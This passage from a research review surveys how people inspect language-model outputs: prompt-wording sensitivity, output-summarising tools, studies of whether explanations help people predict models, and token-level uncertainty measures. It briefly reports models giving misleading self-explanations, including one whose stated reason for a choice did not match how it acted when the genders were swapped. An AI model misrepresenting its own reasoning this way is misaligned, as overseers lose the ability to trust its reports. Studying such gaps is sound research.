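In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between such prompts grew from near zero in the first layer to about 70 in the last. This growth allows a large change in the output but doesn't force one, so the formula explains why sensitivity is possible better than it explains how common it is. All the models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters.

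How much a model's results seem to change with the wording of a prompt depends partly on the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when software graded it by comparing the log probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model graded the responses by their meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5, so much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. The yes-or-no rules in LLM Analyzer and ChainForge can likewise report a change when the model has only phrased its answer differently.

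However, stable averages can hide unstable answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the responses, and only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates. The figure was 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others, so the average can stay stable. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), for example, the average rate of invented authors over 1,004 papers changed little with the wording of the prompt. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but someone editing a single prompt has no other questions to average over.

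### What one edit shows about the edited words

Suppose that replacing "He" with "She" raises the number of "yes" answers from 60 to 75 out of 100. The p-value is about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the user then tries five rewordings of the original prompt that keep its meaning, and gets 49, 57, 66, 72 and 78 "yes" answers. The edit's result lies within that range, so the user has shown that the model reacts to changes in the text, but not that it reacts to gender.

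*Compared to What?* (2026) applies both comparisons to edits of medical prompts. Some edits had effects larger than the variation between repeated runs but not the variation between paraphrases, and others passed both tests. A claim about meaning needs the second test, the comparison with paraphrases. A user can easily do a rough version by hand with 19 harmless rewordings. If the edit were just another rewording, it would shift the answers more than all 19 only one time in 20. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) develops a formal test of the same idea.

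With 30 runs for each of 21 prompts (the original, the edited version and the 19 rewordings), a user has to collect 630 responses to interpret one edit.

### GROVE: many outputs in one graph

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. These researchers usually judged a prompt by reading five to ten outputs in a notebook or text file, and found more than that overwhelming. Reif and colleagues built GROVE to summarise larger sets of outputs.

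GROVE treats each output as a chain of words and merges words from different outputs if they are identical or similar in meaning. It then draws every output as a line through its words from left to right. The lines run together where outputs agree and split where they differ, and words that occur in more outputs appear larger. When a model is asked to name a Greek god, for example, the graph shows that it keeps answering Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and that only the phrasing varies. The user can compare two prompts by giving each its own colour in a shared graph.

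GROVE's merging rule suits short outputs with a similar structure. It scores the similarity of two words, subtracts 0.05 for each position between them, and merges them if the result exceeds 0.5. Two identical words ten positions apart therefore score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and stay separate. Reif and colleagues found the graph unreadable for stories about Seattle generated at a temperature of 1.

They compared the graph with a plain list in three studies with crowdworkers, who took the role of fantasy game designers. Every participant used both displays. In the first study, participants saw two sets of outputs from the same prompt at slightly different temperatures and judged which set was more diverse. In the second, they answered questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name was the most common. In the third, they saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions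 such as which prompt mentioned a name more often. Positive numbers in the table are in the graph's favour.

| Task | Participants | Included in the analysis | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging diversity | 47 | 36 | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Understanding one set | 44 | 26 | −0.057 | −0.098 to −0.015 |
| Comparing two prompts | 40 | 40 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |

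The first two analyses leave out people who ran out of time on one of the displays, 11 in the first and 18 in the second. Those 18 are 41% of the second study's participants, and they were probably not a random selection. If most of them ran out of time on the graph, the graph's true disadvantage is larger than 0.057; if most ran out of time on the list, it is smaller. The list also did better in the third result, which does not have this gap and concerns the task closest to checking an edit.

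In all three studies, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range of outputs, even though they made more mistakes with it in two of them. About 80% liked the idea of combining the graph and list, which GROVE allows, but none of the studies tested the combination.

For the questions about one set of outputs and about two prompts, Reif and colleagues took the correct answers from the outputs on the screen. If a name appeared in five of one prompt's outputs and three of the other's, the correct answer was that the first prompt produced it more often, although such a gap could easily be due to chance. These studies therefore measured how well people read a sample, not how well they judged the model from it.

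### Finding the words that differ

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a method that automatically searches two large sets of outputs for token patterns. These are groups of tokens that occur together systematically more often in one set than in the other. The user then reads the outputs that contain a pattern to find out what it means.

In one example, Llama 2 wrote 500 short stories about a doctor's day, and 73% of the doctors were women. When the prompt named the doctor Smith, Spotlight reported the pattern "He, he", and 99% of the doctors were men. Adding the name also changed the wording of the prompt slightly, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the surname was responsible. But when only the surname was changed, from Smith to Li, 56% of the doctors were women, which suggests that the surname did have an effect.

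The software needs many texts to detect a difference. In a test, 50% of the doctors in one set of texts were men, compared with 80% in the other. The software detected this difference with 50 texts per set but not with 10. It did not detect a difference between 50% and 60%.

Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether people could find differences themselves. They showed 50 crowdworkers two groups of ten short texts, asked what differed between the groups, and included 47 of the workers in the analysis. Without a token pattern, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in the doctors' gender, and only 25% noticed that one group of farming texts mentioned maize and beans while the other mentioned different crops. The researchers had made the farming texts with a single prompt and then swapped the crops in one group, so any other difference was due to chance. But 54% of the people without a pattern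 reported another difference, such as one group being more about machinery.

Showing the pattern significantly raised the share who found the real difference in both cases. The increase is less impressive because the pattern for the farming texts was the words "maize, beans" with a note on which group used them more. Showing the pattern reduced false reports only to 43%. Participants didn't know that the pattern covered every systematic difference, and telling them might have helped.

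### Trees of possible outputs

Users can also inspect the model's alternatives without drawing random samples. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) displays the tree produced by beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation 0.2, the total is 0.10. A less likely first token with a probability of 0.3 and a continuation of 0.6 gives 0.18, so beam search ranks the second text higher. The tree shows each token's probability, and users can put the trees for two versions of a prompt side by side.

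Beam search is not random, so a difference between two trees is not sampling noise. The difference may still come from prompt sensitivity. The tree also contains only a few highly probable texts. Spinner and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two older models, GPT-2 and Bloom, and their user study was qualitative.

Bias can appear in less probable outputs that a short tree or a handful of samples would miss. A word with a 10% chance of appearing in each output will be missing from all ten of ten outputs 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TreeTracer, which fills a gap in a prompt with many words of one kind, such as women's names, and merges hundreds of sampled outputs into a tree. The case studies used 15 words per group and 15 outputs per word. Using many names also makes it less likely that users will mistake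 a quirk of one name for an effect of gender.

TreeTracer then calculates how probable a word would have been after the other group's prompts, even if it never appeared there. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.80 after a prompt about a nurse and 0.60 after one about a receptionist, an average of 0.70. For a doctor and a mechanic, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05, an average of 0.10. The tool divides 0.70 by the sum of the two averages and shows a split of 87.5% to 12.5%. Averages of 0.007 and 0.001 would give the same split, so users also need to check how common the word is.

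Pelossi and colleagues compared the careers that an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, predicted for women and men with a new degree. "Lawyer" split almost evenly, while "doctor" leaned towards men by 59.3% to 40.7%, and "teacher" leaned towards women by 60.2% to 39.8%. They acknowledge that their tool, TreeTracer, doesn't test whether small changes elsewhere in the prompt would alter such results. Seven computer science students rated the tool's usability at 76.9 out of 100, above the usual average of 68, but the study did not measure whether they identified biases correctly.

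### Does seeing several answers change trust?

A single answer can make the model look more certain than it is. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether showing ten answers would change this. Each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, got one question and saw GPT-4's response as a single answer, as ten answers, and as ten answers with similar passages highlighted.

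The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single answer fosters undue trust, but these results do not show that. With 19 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The interviews suggest that people react to the answers in opposite ways. Several participants trusted the model more when its answers agreed, and one said they would no longer check Google. When the answers disagreed, another participant concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about", but a third took the differences as a sign of wide knowledge and a fourth found them lifelike. If some people gain trust and others lose it, average trust may barely change.

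Agreement between samples can also mislead, although disagreement is a common measure of uncertainty. Swoopes and colleagues print ten answers to one of the questions, a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in hers, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

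## Do these tools help people predict what a model will do?

Many of the user studies described so far asked people whether a tool had helped them. Novices who used CafGa, for example, rated it highly for helping them understand the model, but the study didn't test whether they understood it. One way to test this is to hide the model's answer and ask people to predict it. Predicting answers matters in practice because nobody can run a model on every input in advance. A hospital that adopts a model has to anticipate what it will output for future patients.

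### Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and editing

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two prediction tests. In forward simulation, people study some of a model's answers and then predict its answers to new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's answer and predict what the model will answer after a particular edit. With the gangster film review from LIT, the person would see that the model had labelled it negative and then predict the label after "not" is deleted. A user with an input editor could find the answer by running the model, but the test measures whether they have learned enough to predict it without doing so.

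In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) added an editing task, in which people change an input to push the model towards the opposite answer. They argue that predicting the model's answer after seeing a few examples is very hard, because people have to know how everything in the text combines to produce it. Editing is easier, they say, because people can succeed if they know a few words that shift the answer.

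### What a fair test needs

An explanation can reveal the output that people are being asked to predict. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to many variants of an input, also reports the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees that number for a test input can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed explanations for the inputs on which people had to predict the model's output. In their counterfactual test, people saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

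A fair test also needs a baseline without explanations, because people learn something just from seeing examples of a model's answers. Without the baseline, a researcher would credit the explanations with that learning too.

A prediction test also has to account for the model's mistakes. Hase and Bansal's film review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a person who knew nothing about it but judged every review correctly would predict about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose the test reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which lowers this person's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, edits changed the classifier's answer about half the time, so always predicting "no change" also scored about 50%.

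Finally, participants had to answer every question. Anchor, another explanation method, produces rules such as "if the review contains 'bittersweet', the classifier will call it positive". If participants could skip reviews their rules did not cover, a very narrow rule would get a high score.

### Five kinds of explanation, two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with different data and a different explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Half the tests used sentences from film reviews, and the rest used census records from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted the model's answers, saw explanations, and then predicted its answers to the same inputs again.

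The study tested three kinds of explanation besides LIME and Anchor. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that leads the model to the opposite answer. The prototype method shows the stored example that most resembles the input. The third kind combines LIME, Anchor and these two methods. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted the model's answer 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table gives the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points.

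| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two group the same responses in different ways. Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Even if no explanation had any effect, about one change in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance. Each combination of explanation and data had only about four tests, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on census records runs from about 2 to 20 points.

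The prototype method is also a classifier in its own right, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example, so it can't explain an existing language model that works in some other way.

LIME may have done better on census records because every record has the same columns. A person who learns that a large capital gain counts towards a high income can use this for the next record. Learning that "bittersweet" counts as positive helps only with reviews that contain the word.

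One test item shows what made an explanation useful. The classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other small changes. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. Because the edit kept the positive words and replaced the negative one with a similar word, a reader could work out that the label would stay the same. With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

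The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the classifier labelled the review positive. In the edited version, the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the label changed to negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the edited version. LIME gave all five of its words weights below 0.04, so a reader would expect the label to stay the same. Only seven of 13 answers were right. A film critic would also not write "devoid events", and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their edited reviews are unnatural.

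Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, scoring 5.10 on census records, but they raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Ratings also did not predict who would answer correctly. On film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is compatible with a modest link, but it does not support the common practice of evaluating explanations by asking people whether they like them.

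### Editing hotel reviews with a live classifier

Participants in the forward tests had complained that they could not remember what they had learned, and they had seen only examples that someone else had chosen. Arora and colleagues addressed both problems in a study where 173 crowdworkers predicted whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People detect fake reviews with only about 60% accuracy, while the study's BERT classifier reached 89.8%. The classifier must therefore use clues that people don't know about, and a good explanation would reveal them.

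Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident. The prediction and confidence updated as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but not what the review said about the hotel. On average, people made 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's response to about 225 texts.

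The groups differed in what they saw during training. One group saw no explanation. Others saw words highlighted by LIME or by integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For the remaining two groups, Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT's answer 88.2% of the time. One of these groups saw words highlighted according to the linear model's weights. The other also saw global cue words, the 20 words that counted most towards each label. Participants saw no explanations for the test reviews but could still use the live classifier.

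| Explanation during training | Predictions right | Test reviews flipped | Drop in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights of the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Weights and global cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved prediction. All five groups scored close to 58%, which people could have achieved by ignoring the classifier and judging the reviews themselves. If someone judges reviews with 60% accuracy, BERT is 90% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time.

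The editing results are much better. People who had seen the list of global cue words flipped the model's prediction on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, the gain was about 19 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 27). About one in five of their edits in the test added or removed a cue word. The linear model's highlights seemed to help a little even without the list, but that difference could be due to chance.

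A person can know enough about a classifier to change its confidence by editing the input, but not enough to predict its answer. Suppose someone knows how a classifier treats five of the 100 words in a review. If they delete one that counts towards "fake", the classifier's confidence in "fake" will fall whatever the other 95 words do. To predict the answer, they would also need to know the combined effect of those 95 words.

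The list also showed users patterns across reviews directly. The LIME and integrated gradients highlights explain one review at a time, so a user has to notice any patterns across the 20 reviews and remember them. Most attribution displays in input editors also explain one input at a time.

Some highlights helped people only while they were displayed. During training, people shown integrated gradients flipped the model's prediction on 23.6% of reviews, against 15.0% for people without explanations, but the difference was negligible in the test, once the highlights were removed. Arora and colleagues found a larger contrast with a linear classifier. Showing its word weights raised the share of flipped reviews from 8.2% to 36.7% in training, but the corresponding test shares were 16.0% and 15.0%. Since a real tool keeps its display on, the training figures may better show how much it helps people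 find effective edits, though the test figures are a better guide to what people learn.

Everyone in the study by Arora and colleagues could edit the reviews, including the people without explanations. The study therefore compares editing with highlights to editing without them, and can't show whether editing itself helps. That would have required another group that saw the same reviews and predictions but could not change anything. Still, people who had tried some 225 texts on the classifier were poor at predicting it, which suggests that free experimentation may not be enough.

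### Interactive against static explanations

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) varied interactivity in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They recruited 200 people online and explained to them a model that predicted incomes from census records. One group received all the explanations in a written report. The other could get the same explanations in a chat window by choosing questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed.

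Participants first predicted the model's answers for a set of people without any help. In the learning phase, they guessed an answer, saw the model's prediction with its explanations, and then predicted the answer for a slightly altered version of the same person. They then repeated the first test. The two groups had started at a similar level, but the interactive group did significantly better on the repeated test (p = 0.004).

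Mindlin and colleagues report scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question, so the gain is hard to express as a percentage of correct answers. Their test statistic implies that a random member of the interactive group would outscore a random member of the static group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still good evidence.

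The exclusions are a bigger concern, since the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people. Some dropped out or rushed. Mindlin and colleagues removed others for justifying their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a column of random values that the explanations always ranked as least important. Someone who relies on that column has misunderstood the model, so this rule removed people whom the explanations had not helped to understand it. The remaining groups had 53 and 54 people, so the rule is less likely to have heavily favoured one group.

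The interactive group did not feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident. They did better only in the final test, not on the altered cases during the learning phase. Choosing a question may make people think harder about what they don't know, or a full report may be too much to read. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Nobody in this study edited an input freely. Mindlin and colleagues found only one earlier experiment that had measured how an explanation interface affected people's understanding. In that 2019 experiment, Hao-Fei Cheng and others let people change the inputs to a decision-making algorithm and see the new predictions. Understanding improved, but Mindlin and colleagues object that the experiment didn't measure how well people could have guessed the answers beforehand.

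Studies with images are less encouraging. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, asked 18 people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, to accept or reject a model's identification of a bird. They were right 72.68% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57% when they could also choose which parts of the picture the model should use and watch its answer change. The difference was not significant. Participants judged whether the model was right rather than predicting its answer, so the result doesn't rule out a gain in prediction.

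Testing a model by editing its input can make a consistently wrong answer look more trustworthy. When the model was wrong and kept its answer after the user's changes, people correctly rejected the answer only 52.6% of the time. When the model changed to another wrong answer, they rejected the original 62.1% of the time.

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, watched 24 people use mock-ups of several kinds of interactive explanation. One kind let them edit a picture of a bird through six menus, for example by changing a red wing to a blue one. Each menu had two options, giving 64 possible pictures, which half of the participants found overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and put it back before trying the next, which is sensible but can't reveal how features work together. Six people used the edits to correct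 a misreading of the original explanation. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the interactive and static versions, and the study did not test prediction.

None of these experiments used a language model. There still seems to be no study that directly compares people who edit prompts with people who read a fixed explanation, then tests how well each group predicts what the model will do.

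### When a language model explains itself

Most people now get explanations of a language model's answers from the model itself. Hong and Roth (2026) tested these explanations with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. Participants saw a question and its answer, predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, which was either its step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards.

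Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The results depended on how the follow-up question differed from the original.

| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
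| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about −3 to +7 points. The gain is too small to distinguish from no effect, although Hong and Roth describe it as an improvement. People's average confidence of 4.38 out of 5 is hard to justify when more than a third of their predictions were wrong, but the scale doesn't measure probability, so we can't calculate exactly how overconfident they were.

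The participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and one person used the eligibility requirement to predict its answer to a follow-up question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations did not mention the condition that the follow-up changed, so they did not help people predict the answer. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct first guess.

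### AI models as stand-ins for people

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about individual cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other AI models, rather than people, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed from the first in at most two features.

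Self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already good has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also report

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanations have removed a third of the errors (0.10 / 0.30, or 33%). Their results range from 11% to 37%. The same formula gives about 5% (0.020 / 0.386) for Hong and Roth's human participants.

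Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. But roughly 5% to 15% of the model's own explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

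These results may be weak evidence about human readers. Hong and Roth also gave their task to two AI judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The judges could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. The AI judges also gave the same answer as the human participants only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

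Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that their AI predictors often solved the task themselves instead of working out what the model under study would do. Given only the task description and the label names, with no examples of the model's behaviour, a predictor matched over 70% of the model's answers on several datasets. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so always giving the correct label would score 50%, and reaching 70% also required matching at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of the predictor's answers.

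Replacing the labels with names such as "Class 0" stops a predictor from solving the task directly. But the explanation that then scored best only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and gave no information about how the model decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test of this kind, so that researchers can see whether real explanations score higher.

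Tests with AI predictors can still help researchers choose which explanations to test with people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to predict how other models would answer edited questions. Among explanations based on attribution scores, those that pointed to whole sentences helped the most. Rewriting the explanations more fluently did not reliably make them more useful.

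### Checking explanations against real edits

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from behaviour that models show in ordinary use. Their software looks for surprising responses, edits the prompt to find the cause, and collects 30 responses to each version. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

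Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. This claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. The agent could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal values into words or labelled features.

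None of the tools improved predictions. The researchers scored the AI predictor by how often it gave a higher probability to a true claim than to a false one. This score was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools also didn't help when the researchers tested a second model under study and two other AI predictors, and one of those predictors did considerably worse with two of the tools.

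One tool, which describes internal values in plain sentences, led the agent to change its prediction on about one claim in eight, usually to say that the edit wouldn't change the model's behaviour. As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. Attention views also fail to show this causal link.

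The predictors could only read the model's internal values, because an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could do the same. Running a specific edit several times is therefore a more reliable way to learn its effect than any of the explanations tested here. Prediction is needed for inputs that nobody has thought of yet, and for causes that no simple edit can isolate, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

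### Why confidence outruns accuracy

The gap Hong and Roth found between confidence and accuracy fits Rozenblit and Keil's earlier finding that people believe they know how bicycles and zips work until someone asks them to explain the mechanism in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this earlier finding to a study by Chromik and others, in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

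An explanation of one answer makes people feel sure because it gives them reasons for that answer. But the answer to the next question may depend on something the explanation left out, as it did for many of Hong and Roth's participants. Readers can easily judge whether an explanation makes sense, but they can't see what is missing from it.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197. One tool, SHAP, calculates Shapley values. The other builds models that add up a separate curve for each column of a table, so users can inspect every curve. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was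 ready for deployment. In the earlier example of two pregnancy cues, someone who used a cue's Shapley value to predict the effect of removing that cue would often be wrong.

Users can test their understanding by writing down a prediction before they rerun an edited prompt. Mindlin and colleagues had all participants guess the model's answer before seeing it, partly to stop them from skimming the explanations. Their results also give users a reason not to rely on their impression of what helps. The 15 people who improved the most asked far more often than the 15 who improved the least what would happen if a single attribute changed, yet both groups rated the answers to that question as the least useful.

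## Where do uncertainty displays get their numbers?

Uncertainty displays are meant to help people judge whether a model's answer is right. Their numbers come from four sources: the probability of each token the model produced, the entropy across all the candidates for that token, disagreement between repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked. There are several sources because a language model has no single level of confidence to display.

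### Token probability and the choice of formula

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model has to compute them anyway. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, present open-source software that records them for open-weight models. It also reports each one as a surprisal:

surprisal = −log p

This is the log probability with its sign reversed, so the less probable a token was, the higher its surprisal.

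Readers care about words and statements rather than tokens, so a tool usually has to combine several probabilities into one score. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their log probabilities are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, with a mean of about −0.34. The word heatmap by Villavicencio and colleagues uses

uncertainty = 1 − e^(mean log probability)

which gives 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Another formula subtracts the product of the probabilities from 1. The product, 0.36, is the probability that the model writes exactly these three tokens in a row, so the uncertainty is 0.64. A tool can also score the word by its least probable token, which gives 0.50. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe versions of all three. The table applies them to some made-up cases.

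| Text | From the mean | From the least probable token | From the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Word with one token at 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sentence with 50 tokens at 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Sentence with 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Which of the two words looks more doubtful depends on the formula. A heatmap shades the one-token word more darkly if it uses the mean, and the three-token word if it uses either of the other formulas.

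The product penalises length, as the third row shows. Shorinwa and colleagues say this is why token probabilities work poorly for long answers, and why many methods use the mean instead. But the mean can hide a single improbable token, such as the wrong year in an otherwise routine sentence. To avoid both problems, some methods give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

### Entropy

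Token probability describes only the token the model produced. Entropy describes the whole set of candidates at that point:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

with one term for every token in the vocabulary. It is the average surprisal of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the model produces a token with a probability of 0.5 at two points in a text. At the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69. At the second, 50 other tokens have 0.01 each, and the entropy is 2.65. A heatmap of token probabilities would shade the two produced tokens the same. Entropy is easier to interpret if you raise e to its power, which gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. That number is 2 at the first point and about 14 at the second.

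Entropy can also reveal when the software has picked an unlikely token by chance. If one candidate has a probability of 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each, the software will occasionally pick one of the five. The surprisal of that token is 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.28, which shows that the model strongly favoured another token.

LogitScope adds a third measure, varentropy, the variance of the candidates' surprisals. Ahmed and colleagues interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that the model's probability is split between distinct options. That reading is doubtful, because two equally probable options have the same surprisal and therefore a varentropy of zero. By contrast, the point in the example above with one leading candidate and 50 unlikely ones has a varentropy of 3.8.

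Ahmed and colleagues tried the software on the opening of the US Declaration of Independence, using a very small model with 135 million parameters. When they reversed the word order, the average entropy rose from 1.70 to 6.33. They suggest that high entropy often accompanies invented facts, but they do not test this, and they warn that a model can also be wrong when entropy is low.

### Free wording and confident errors

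Token-level numbers measure how predictable text is, and their main weakness is that predictable text can be false. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a model writing code put 1 where the program needed −1. Highlighting by token probability marked the function's name, which was correct, and left the mistake unmarked. A programmer can name a function in many ways, so any particular name has a low probability.

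False statements can also consist almost entirely of probable tokens. Shorinwa and colleagues point out that everything after a wrong token may be highly probable given that token. Suppose a model names the wrong city as someone's birthplace. The first token of the city's name may be improbable, but the rest of the name, the country and a remark about the local football club could all have probabilities near 1. A heatmap would then mark only that first token. If the model learned the error from its training data, even the first token may be unmarked.

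Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They create several slightly different versions of a model by adding random noise to the parameters of its attention layers, and compare the versions' probabilities for the next token:

total uncertainty = entropy of the averaged probabilities

uncertainty from free choice = average of the versions' entropies

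uncertainty from lack of knowledge = the first minus the second

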